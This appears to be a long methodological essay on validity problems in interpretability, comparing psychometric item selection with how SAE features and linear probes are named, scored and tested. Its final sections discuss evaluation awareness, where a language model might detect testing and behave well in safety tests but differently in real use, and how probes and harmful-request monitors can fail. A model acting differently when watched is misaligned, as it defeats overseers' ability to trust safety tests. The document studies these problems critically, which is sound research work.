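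Real questions often break these assumptions. A tester can then conclude that the Rasch model is wrong for this exam, or delete the questions that do not fit. Goldstein (1979), in *Consequences of Using the Rasch Model for Educational Assessment*, quotes the researchers Willmott and Fowles, who favored deletion and wrote that "items should fit the model". Goldstein objected that the questions that fit would then define what the exam measures. For example, ten-year-olds learn arithmetic in different orders and by different methods, so some questions will be easy for children from one school and hard for those from another. Those questions would not fit the model, but they may be the ones an education authority cares about. The remaining questions could cover only the arithmetic that all schools teach in the same way.

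The mix of questions also affects which ones get deleted. Goldstein and Blinkhorn (1982), in *The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit*, imagine a mathematics exam that contains both algebra and geometry, taken by pupils who differ in how good they are at each. The analysis will flag the questions on whichever topic has fewer of them as misfitting. So a question can be flagged because the examiner wrote few of its kind, even if it is no worse than the others. An interpretability team that threw out "inconsistent" prompts would have the same problem. Among 180 short questions and 20 long pasted documents, the documents would look like outliers, and if the numbers were reversed, the questions would.

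Goldstein and Blinkhorn were responding to a study of two Scottish physics papers, in which 38 and 37 of the 40 questions fitted. They thought the check was too weak to mean much. In another researcher's comparison on several datasets, a more sensitive check raised the average share of misfitting questions from 16% to 69%. Goldstein and Blinkhorn also noted that questions teachers considered unsuitable for their pupils fitted less well, which would be expected if misfit partly reflects what a school has taught.

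Even a perfect fit does not show that the remaining questions measure anything. In 1978 Robert Wood showed that coin tosses can fit the Rasch model extremely well. A table of coin tosses is a special case of the model, in which b + c is zero for every person and question, so p is always one half. In *Wood's coin-tossing article*, Bramley (2011) reports repeating the exercise and getting the same good fit, but the software also gave a reliability of zero because the imaginary candidates did not differ in ability. Bramley concluded that good fit is necessary but not sufficient.

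Coin tosses are an extreme case, and a reliability check catches them. The psychologist Paul Barrett described a more worrying case in a reply to Bramley. He and a colleague had applied the Rasch model to all 90 questions of a well-known personality questionnaire. As Barrett remembers it, they rejected about half of the questions, and the rest fitted pretty well even though they still came from four different scales, including extraversion and neuroticism. The remaining questions appeared to measure one thing, although they measured four according to the questionnaire's own theory.

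### When agreement between items is a bad sign

Testers have a less technical habit with a similar effect, which is to prefer questions that agree with one another. They usually measure agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which for k questions with an average correlation of r between them is

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Alpha ranges from 0, when the questions are unrelated, to 1, when they all give the same information. In *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, Boyle (1991) points out that a high alpha, which many researchers treat as a sign of quality, may just mean that someone has rephrased one question several times. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the result a "bloated specific", meaning a narrow topic that looks like a broad trait because the test has so many questions about it.

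This can happen because each question measures something stable and specific to itself, as well as the trait it shares with the others. Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* reports that, for nine questions on impulsivity, answers to different questions correlate 0.11 on average, while answers to the same question several weeks apart correlate 0.52. Much of what looks like noise in a question is therefore stable content specific to that question. Averaging over varied questions tends to cancel that content out, while averaging over rephrasings of one question keeps it.

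In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described the awkward consequence as the attenuation paradox. Past a certain point, making the items of a test agree more can make the test *less* valid. A simple version needs one more formula, which Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Alternative metaphors for validity*, set beside the one for alpha. If each of k items correlates v with the construct, their total correlates

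k·v / √(k + k(k − 1)·r)

with it. The average correlation r appears only in the denominator, so if v stays the same, more agreement between items means a lower correlation between the total and the construct. For ten items that each correlate 0.4 with the construct:

| Average correlation between items | Alpha | Total score's correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
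| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The last row explains the others because ten items that correlate perfectly amount to ten copies of one item, so their total measures the construct no better than a single item does. If the construct were the only thing the items had in common, two items that each correlate 0.4 with it would correlate 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with each other. When the average correlation between items is 0.6, most of it must come from something else they share, such as wording.

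The table holds v fixed at 0.4, which is reasonable when the items agree more because they have become more alike. If they agree more because each has become less noisy, v rises too. If the items share only the construct, raising v to 0.6 gives an alpha of 0.85 and a total that correlates 0.92 with the construct. A high alpha is therefore a problem only if it comes from items repeating one another, and we cannot tell from alpha alone whether it does.

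Loevinger's own version of the paradox concerned questions that people either pass or fail. If ten questions are equally hard and very precise, they all divide people at the same point and reveal little about differences among people on either side of it. Lord (1954) replied in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure for this case, because the relation between score and ability is curved. With a suitable measure, the paradox still occurs but over a smaller range. Lord also thought it was easy to exaggerate how often the paradox affects real exams.

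An interpretability team might compare a thousand candidate features on ten prompts, much as an exam compares its candidates. If all ten prompts come from one template, a feature that responds to the template's crime words will do well on all ten, and one that ignores those words will do badly on all ten. The best features will be almost the same for every prompt, and the team may take this as a sign that the ranking is solid. The results would vary more across ten very different prompts, but a feature that did well on most of them would be a better candidate for the label "harmful request".

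### The defence from experimental control

An experimentalist might reply that prompts should be chosen carefully so that they differ in only one respect. If a team compares "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" with "How do I pick my neighbour's gift?", only one word has changed, so a difference in the activations can't come from length, layout or politeness. Two prompts from real users would differ in many ways, and nobody could tell which of them mattered. Advocates of the Rasch model made much the same case. Wright and Mead (1979), in *Investigating Fit with the Rasch Model*, argue that measurement always takes place among many influences and succeeds only with enough control for one of them to dominate. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* advises settling on a simple conception of what happens when a person answers a question, and then trying to write questions for which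 it holds.

Selecting prompts that suit the method is justified when the claim is only that a mechanism exists. For example, a clean demonstration on a narrow set of sums is enough to show that a language model has a mechanism for carrying a 1. Because the claim is about those sums, the average over them is the right measure and does not inflate the result, so no sample of real usage is needed.

We cannot tell from two-digit sums in six phrasings how the model usually adds. A user may paste in an invoice and ask for the total, or write the numbers out as words in Portuguese, and the model may use the same mechanism there or a quite different one. Controlling the prompts this tightly rules out other explanations, but it also keeps us from learning whether changes in format or language affect the mechanism.

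The correctness filter is harder to judge. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally do a task well for a mechanistic analysis of it to be meaningful. This is plainly true for GPT-2 Small, an old model that gets none of their additions right, but less clear for Gemma, which answers 65% correctly. Gemma's wrong answers could come from its usual mechanism with an error at some step, or from a different mechanism, and a study that drops them can't show which. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to explain failures. Until someone does, the results support claims only about how Gemma adds when it gets the sum right.

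People who design ability tests choose items differently. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that under the Rasch model an item is most informative about ability when the chance of success is one half. If p is the chance of success, the information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. If a study keeps only the prompts that were answered correctly, the answers no longer help to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. This doesn't harm a study of how the model succeeds, but for many safety purposes the failures matter more. A team that wants to catch the harmful requests its model wrongly answers can't learn much from requests the model correctly refused.

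Control and breadth also conflict less than the experimentalist suggests. The two prompts in each pair have to match closely, but the pairs need not resemble one another. A team can write one matched pair in German, another inside a long document and a third in the middle of a role-play. Only the harmful element changes within each pair, so the comparison still isolates a cause, and the team also learns whether the effect holds across settings. This takes more work than filling in a template, and some methods will not run on every pair, but it addresses most of the experimentalist's worry.

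### Removing defective prompts

The other defence is that some items are bad. Shaw (1991), in *Fits about "Misfit"*, compares a misfitting question to a stretched tape measure, which any sensible person would throw away. Test sets for language models contain many candidates for removal, such as prompts with the wrong label, questions with two right answers, and sentences cut off halfway.

Users of the Rasch model have also denied that they delete questions as mechanically as their critics suppose. *Content Validity, Construct Validity and Misfitting Items* (Bohlig and Fisher, 1998) is an exchange that begins with the question of how testers can drop questions just because they do not fit the model, if an exam has to represent a whole subject, as Messick required. Geoff Masters, who had used the model for more than twenty years, did not know anyone who deleted questions without considering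 the subject as a whole. He followed a colleague's rule of never deleting a question on statistical grounds unless he could also see something wrong with its content. Sometimes the problem was how the subject had been defined. In data on spoken language, speaking and listening turned out to be separate skills, and Masters concluded that performance in such an area needs more than one score. Trevor Bond summarized misfit as a reason to think again rather than to throw the question out.

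That rule is sound, but it can bias the score if people look for faults only where the result disappoints them. Suppose a team has 200 prompts, 20 of them mislabeled, and a feature that classifies 80% of prompts correctly. It gets 144 of the 180 correctly labeled prompts right. On the 20 mislabeled prompts it appears to be right only 4 times, because its 16 correct classifications count as errors. The measured score is 148 out of 200, or 74%.

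If the team rechecks every label and removes the 20 bad prompts, it gets the correct score of 144 out of 180, or 80%. If it rechecks only the 52 apparent errors, it finds and removes 16 of the bad prompts, and the score is 148 out of 184, still about 80%. But the other 36 errors are genuine, and some of those prompts will seem ambiguous to the reviewers. If they also remove a quarter of these 36, the score rises to 148 out of 175, or 85%. Had they applied the same standard to all the prompts, they would have removed about as large a share of the successes, and the score would have stayed near 80%.

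The rule for excluding prompts has to be independent of the test's result. A team can partly ensure this by writing the rule down before running the test and applying it to every prompt, ideally with reviewers who do not know how the feature responded. A rule that discards prompts the language model answers wrongly is not independent, even if it is written in advance, because the activations under study also produce the answer.

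A rule can also be correlated with the results without referring to them. Whether a name is a single token depends only on how the models split text, so nobody can use that requirement to hide a failure. But tokenisers tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones, and a model may well handle common names better. If it does, Cov(S, m) is above zero even though nobody looked at m. To find out, the team would have to test some names that span several tokens, using a measure that can score answers of that length.

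## Features that respond to only part of the concept they are named after

Selection by fit is most severe when researchers choose texts by the result they want to test. They do this whenever they name a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, as Templeton and colleagues did with their top-20 lists. A text that does not activate the feature cannot appear on such a list, however well it fits the label.

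Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests, and the "harmful request" feature fires on 1,000 of them, all short English questions, and on nothing harmless. Every text on the list is then harmful, so the label looks perfect, but the feature misses 90% of harmful requests. In the notation of the previous section, m is 1 if the feature fires on a harmful request, and S is 1 if the request is on the list. The list includes only requests the feature fires on, so the average of m among listed requests is always 1, whatever the average over all harmful requests. The naming procedure therefore cannot reveal whether the feature covers only part of its concept, a problem called construct underrepresentation.

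### One neuron, several meanings

The list also depends on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, which they called neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they then looked at the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most.

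Neuron 221 appeared to respond to song titles when tested on Quora questions, since the sentences that activated it most asked what various songs mean. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as a wartime air battle. Those from the novels described people taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have given the neuron a sensible name, but each list would have led to a different one. The researchers counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

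In a control experiment, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's vector space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. There is no reason to think that a random direction represents a concept, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is very weak evidence that the neuron represents one.

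Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to BERT placing similar sentences close together. If one sentence lies far along a direction, its neighbours often do too, so the top ten sentences seem to share a theme. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the theme differs from one collection to the next.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of concept. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere, so that moving along it from any starting point leads to, for example, more sentences about math. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one collection's sentences lie. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction. To look for directions, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group.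 Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce across all four, so some global directions exist, but most of the patterns found in one collection did not hold in all four.

A dataset-level concept can support the same-kind claim from the first section but not the usage claim. The BERT figures may not apply to SAE features, since researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons respond to so many things. The control with random directions is still relevant, however. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which SAEs with random feature directions, or SAEs trained on random networks, scored close to ordinary SAEs on interpretability.

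### What an automated interpretability score measures

Language models produce those scores, because a typical SAE has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read through. One model, the explainer, takes texts that activate a feature and writes a one-sentence description of it. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict when the feature fires. In simulation, the scorer estimates the feature's activation on every word. In detection, it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked words in a text fit the description.

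Showing the scorer texts on which the feature is inactive may not fix the problem with top-20 lists, because researchers usually draw those texts at random, and a random text rarely contains the concept. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions coffee and the feature misses half of them. Then roughly one inactive text in 2,000 mentions coffee, and a test with 20 inactive texts has about a 1% chance of including one. The description "mentions of coffee" would therefore score almost perfectly even though the feature misses half of all mentions.

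Automatic descriptions also tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out, and the description will still get a perfect score because the scoring texts come from the same dataset.

A high score may not even depend on the description. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software that built the tests marked an average of 1.9 words in activating texts and 3.6 in silent ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the silent texts, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and silent texts) of 0.969. The language models that read the descriptions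 reached 0.838. A rule that was not given the number in advance still beat them on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844. Chen did not find that the language models were using this clue, and removing it left the score of the one tested about the same. The study also does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. It does show that we can learn little about a description from a score such as 0.9 until we know what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same items.

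A feature's score also depends on which texts are sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly on fresh samples from one collection. In detection, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance for one language model and 7% for another. Average scores barely changed, so a paper that reports only averages would not show the problem. In most cases, the ten best features on one sample were no more likely than chance to be among the best on the next. The type of SAE mattered much less than these testing choices.

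### Writing new texts that a feature should catch

When a feature gets a low score, the description may be wrong, or the feature itself may be erratic. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, raises this as an objection to the whole procedure. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid it by leaving out the description. Their method has four steps:

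1. Search 2 million tokens of text for 15 passages that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Keep only about ten tokens on either side of the point where the feature fires.
2. Show the passages to a language model and ask for ten new ones that share what the examples have in common and differ in the ways the examples differ.
3. Run the new passages through the language model under study.
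4. Record the share that activate the feature. This is the feature's sensitivity.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. Across all the features analysed, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, which have more features. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million.

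A feature could score low on sensitivity because the new texts were poor imitations of its activating examples. To check this, human annotators compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated it. With so few texts, the 83% could easily be off by 15 points, so the check cannot rule out a moderate difference. But only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the examples, so most of the misses were probably due to the feature rather than the text.

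This method measures sensitivity only on texts that imitate those on which the feature already fires. If the "harmful request" feature fires only on English questions about locks and poisons, the language model will write more English questions about locks and poisons, and sensitivity may be close to 100%. The method therefore tests the same-kind claim. Low sensitivity is also evidence against the usage claim, but high sensitivity does little to support it.

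### The study's own selection

Tian and colleagues also had to select which features to test. They sampled 10,000 features from the million-feature SAE and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating passages and still fired on at least 90% of their own passages after shortening. The requirement about shortened passages accounted for most of the exclusions.

In their figures for 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the requirement about shortened passages and 0.98 after it, with about 36% of features removed. By the inflation formula from the previous section, the removed features must have averaged about 0.55. That average is low partly because of the method. If a feature depends on a word 50 tokens earlier, it cannot fire on a short generated passage. This justifies removing the feature from the test, but not assuming that it would otherwise have done as well as the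 rest.

Tian and colleagues say that their selection favours common and simple features. The results probably overstate the sensitivity of SAE features in general, perhaps by a lot. The fall with width may be steeper than it looks, too, because the requirement removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the million-feature ones. (The fall remained when they tried other cut-offs.)

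One fault has the opposite effect and lowers the sensitivity scores. In about 30% of the generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and these passages failed more often. This may explain three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero. But it affects only a few extreme scores, while the screening removed four fifths of the features.

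### Feature absorption

Some features fail to fire on part of their concept for a known reason. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines hierarchical concepts, such as "math" and "algebra". Every algebra text is a math text, so we would expect a "math" feature to fire on algebra. But training can switch the feature off there, because doing so lowers the penalty that keeps SAE activations sparse.

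Suppose the language model represents "math" and "algebra" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present in its activation on an algebra text. The SAE could activate a math feature and an algebra feature at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. Or its algebra feature could point halfway between the two directions and activate alone at strength √2, about 1.41. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, but the second has a smaller total. In the second case, the algebra feature has absorbed the math direction, and the math feature fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra.

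Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in a toy setting with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. But when a narrower concept could occur only together with a broader one, the feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the feature for the narrower concept was active.

"A is for Absorption" studied real language models using spelling, where the right answer is never in doubt. One SAE for Gemma-2 2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect). It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. Turning off the "short" feature made the model much less inclined to give S as the first letter, but it made little difference once the "starts with S" direction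 had been removed from that feature. So the model did represent the first letter of "short", though anyone who watched only the "starts with S" feature would have concluded otherwise. The paper calls this absorption and found it in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

The same pressure can erase specific concepts instead. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. Let λ be the penalty for each active feature, and α² the error from ignoring what is special about one member. If k members are present, coding them separately costs kλ, while a single "fruit" feature costs λ + kα². The single feature is cheaper when

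λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two members, the threshold is 2α², so whether a "banana" feature exists can depend on a training setting as well as on what the language model represents.

### Coffee features and coffins

Features that people find by searching for a concept's label can also respond to only part of that concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate the main results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama-3.1 8B with public SAEs, and succeeded in their basic tests. One coffee feature fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. Features for sadness and for phrases like "would have" also matched their labels.

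The feature in the title carries the automatic label "references to coffee" but responds to the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". This is the opposite fault to underrepresentation, because the feature fires where the concept is absent. But the study found coffee features that miss coffee as well:

| Automatic label | Fires on | Does not fire on |
|---|---|---|
| mentions of coffee and related terms | "coffee", "espresso" | "portafilter", "ristretto", "crema" |
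| words related to coffee | "frappuccino", "arabica" | every other coffee term tested |
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", even "poison" | "coffee" on its own |

Someone looking for a coffee detector by label would have more than 150 features to choose from across the model's layers, and the labels would not show which ones work. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative study, so the examples show that such faults exist in a widely used set of features, but not how common they are.

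### Small changes of wording

Two studies from later in 2026 measured how often features stop firing when the wording changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether features that had fired on the original still fired. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. In a wide SAE for GPT-2, features that fire on at least half of all inputs still fired on the paraphrase 96% of the time. For rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the rate was 58%, and 47% on a larger set of new texts. Features for dangerous requests or deception are likely to be rare, so the average over all features may be a poor guide to them.

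Huang and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity of rare features to crowding near the cut-off. Many rare features only just make it into the top k, and a slight rewording is enough for another feature to displace them. When the team varied k and the width of the SAE separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.65 to 0.50, while width made hardly any difference. This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. The studies used different kinds of SAE and selected features differently, which may explain the conflict. A change to the training method raised the sensitivity of rare features by about nine points in GPT-2 but did not help in Gemma-2 9B.

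Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features, in language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, so absorption is probably not the main cause. Some of the lost features may never have been about shovels. For example, a feature for "noun straight after an article" should switch off when an adjective comes in between.

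### Whether a narrower label would help

The best defence of SAE features is that the fault lies in their labels. If a feature fires on "coff", we can call it the "coff" feature, and the error disappears. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the language model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", as the new label would lead us to expect. The feature that misses "portafilter" could likewise be a good feature for coffee drinks. On this view, most features are fine anyway, since only 6% of the interpretable ones in the study by Tian and colleagues had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

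The 6% figure offers limited reassurance because it covers only features that passed the screening. Of the 10,000 sampled features, only 1,265 are known to combine a high interpretability score with a sensitivity above 0.5. The others may be fine, but the study does not show it. An audit also usually needs several features to work at once. If someone picked 20 interpretable features at random, the chance that at least one had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less would be about 72%.

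Relabelling a feature works only when people can describe which texts it misses, and often they cannot. In the sensitivity study, annotators could not tell most of the missed texts from the ones that activated the feature, so it is hard to see what a narrower label would be. With absorption, the accurate label would be something like "starts with S, except *short*", with further exceptions that nobody could find from the top-activating texts. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of features that split a concept between them with no clear boundary, for instance by each firing on an arbitrary share of math terms. Each feature looks clean by itself, so scoring features one at a time does not reveal the problem.

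A narrower label also changes what the feature is useful for. "Short English questions about locks and poisons" may be an accurate name for the "harmful request" feature, and a researcher studying how the language model handles such questions can use the feature just as well under that name. But a company that wants to catch harmful requests still needs a way to detect the others. It could monitor several features together, which helps when a concept is split cleanly between them. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for lower-case and capital L, and a probe that used both identified words beginning with L much better than a probe that used either alone. To find out whether its set of features misses some harmful requests, however, the company needs harmful requests that it collected without using those features.

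## Probes that respond to the template instead of the concept

A probe is trained on prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, a collection the company lacked, so it is not limited to requests that some feature already catches. But if the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in layout, the probe may learn to detect the layout instead of the harm.

### A table with two empty cells

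Suppose a team takes 500 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark, where every prompt is a bare command such as "Write instructions for opening a locked car", and 500 harmless prompts from chat logs, where people say hello and explain what they need.

| | Bare command | Chatty message |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 prompts | none |
| Harmless | none | 500 prompts |

In these prompts, every harmful request is a bare command and no harmless request is, so a probe trained on one label is also trained on the other. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't help, because they follow the same pattern. The test is too easy because a probe can score well by detecting the layout, which is not part of the concept being tested (a case of construct-irrelevant variance).

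A real probe will probably respond to a mixture of the two. Let c be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, let t be 1 for bare commands and 0 for chatty messages, and suppose

score = a·c + b·t + noise

where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the two filled cells c equals t, so the average scores of the two classes differ by a + b, and the data cannot show how much of that comes from harm. In the two empty cells t is the opposite of c, and the difference is a − b. A difference of D gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

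| a (harm) | b (layout) | AUROC, filled cells | AUROC, empty cells | AUROC, all four cells equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.835 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.079 | 0.649 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.500 |

All five probes get the same excellent score on the team's test, but the probe in the fourth row would rank harmless commands above harmful chatty messages more than nine times out of ten. To tell these probes apart, the team has to include prompts with and without the concept in every format.

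### The claim about evaluation awareness

The best-documented case concerns evaluation awareness, which is whether a language model detects that it is being tested. A model that detects this might behave well in safety tests but differently in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it is being tested suggests that it is, so researchers have looked for evidence of this awareness in its activations.

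Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions asking whether the model was being evaluated, each with the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe was the average activation at the answer letter for "Yes" minus the average for "No". On 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use), it reached an AUROC of 0.816 at the best layer. On the same prompts, a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe detected evaluation awareness and was not exploiting spurious correlations.

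They then applied the probe to prompts used to test models for deception. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts from an insider-trading scenario, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, and 81% from a set of role-plays, but only 37% from a set of short scenarios. They took this as a sign that many safety tests already look artificial to models.

The two versions of each training question differ only in the answer, so the probe could not have learned the layout of benchmarks from them. The problem is in the test set, where, as Noël (2026) points out in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "choices" for the testing prompts and "write" and "message"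 for the deployment prompts. Length alone gives 0.595, so the baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used were too weak to reveal the problem. They did notice that their probe misclassified some user messages resembling maths problems as tests, which is a symptom of the same problem.

The word counter's 0.993 and the probe's 0.816 can't be compared fairly, because only the word counter learned from the test set's labels. Noël therefore ran another check on probes that a later study had released and scored on the same prompts. For each pair of training answers, Noël randomly chose which one to label as the sign of testing, so the resulting directions carried no information about evaluation. The later study had scored probes by how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. On that measure, the directions from random labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published values. Noël presents this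 as a finding about the test set, which leaves open whether models represent being tested.

Surface words are not always a confound. Noël found that word counts also separate harmful from harmless instructions in a widely used set at 0.993, but a word like "bomb" is itself partly a sign of harm. The word "choices" has no such connection to being tested, since many users paste in multiple-choice homework.

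Researchers still use this kind of test set. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 matched pairs of texts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models, but the test again compared benchmark questions with messages from real conversations. They also checked whether the probe's score predicted when a model would write that it was being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of six models it was no better than for a random direction. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because the models showed any sign of evaluation awareness in at most 6% of their responses.

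### Filling the empty cells

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled all four cells for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of the two usual cells held questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the other held opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. The benchmark questions were longer, so Devbunova sampled user messages to match their lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each class.

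Devbunova created ordinary requests in benchmark layout by having another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in conversational form were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can reason about conversations.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token, trained only on the two usual cells. A second probe was trained on all four. At layer 24, they classified these shares of prompts as evaluation:

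| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | test | conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | ordinary use | conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe almost perfectly separated the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, and its answers in the other two cells followed the layout almost completely. Results at other layers were similar. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%.

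This shows that a probe can separate benchmark questions from user messages almost perfectly without measuring evaluation awareness, so a good score on that comparison is weak evidence that a probe measures it. The result does not directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, because they trained their probe on yes/no pairs and used a much larger model. Devbunova claims only that the standard training data cannot isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

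### What the repaired probe may have learned

Training on all four cells cut the false positive rate from 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the repaired probe learned the underlying concept. But in the two new cells, all the conversational tests come from MuTual, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the ordinary requests in benchmark layout. The held-out test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe could score well just by recognising the sources.

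A linear probe could do this even if the model has no direction that represents evaluation. If each source forms its own cluster of activations, a flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions can usually separate any two of the four clusters from the other two. The probe could use one cue that marks genuine benchmark questions and an unrelated cue that marks MuTual.

It is also doubtful that the MuTual prompts are tests. The original task requires a model to reason about a whole dialogue, but these prompts use only the opening line, which may be an ordinary remark. Devbunova calls this use of the dataset an approximation. If a line contains nothing to test, the standard probe's 0% could be correct, and the repaired probe's 100% would be hard to explain except by recognition of the source.

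Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections written to test how models handle harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Perhaps the model does not represent these prompts as tests, since many could have come from a malicious user. But a probe that only learned to recognise its four training sources could give the same result. A better check would keep whole sources out of training, for instance by testing the repaired probe on conversational tests from a source other than MuTual.

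### The follow-up

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues reused Devbunova's prompts with a wide range of open models. They first asked the models which prompts were evaluations. On ordinary transcripts, where layout and purpose go together, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714. On the crossed prompts, the best was 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.644 to 0.491. It correctly classified over 90% of the genuine benchmark questions but almost none of the user requests in benchmark layout.

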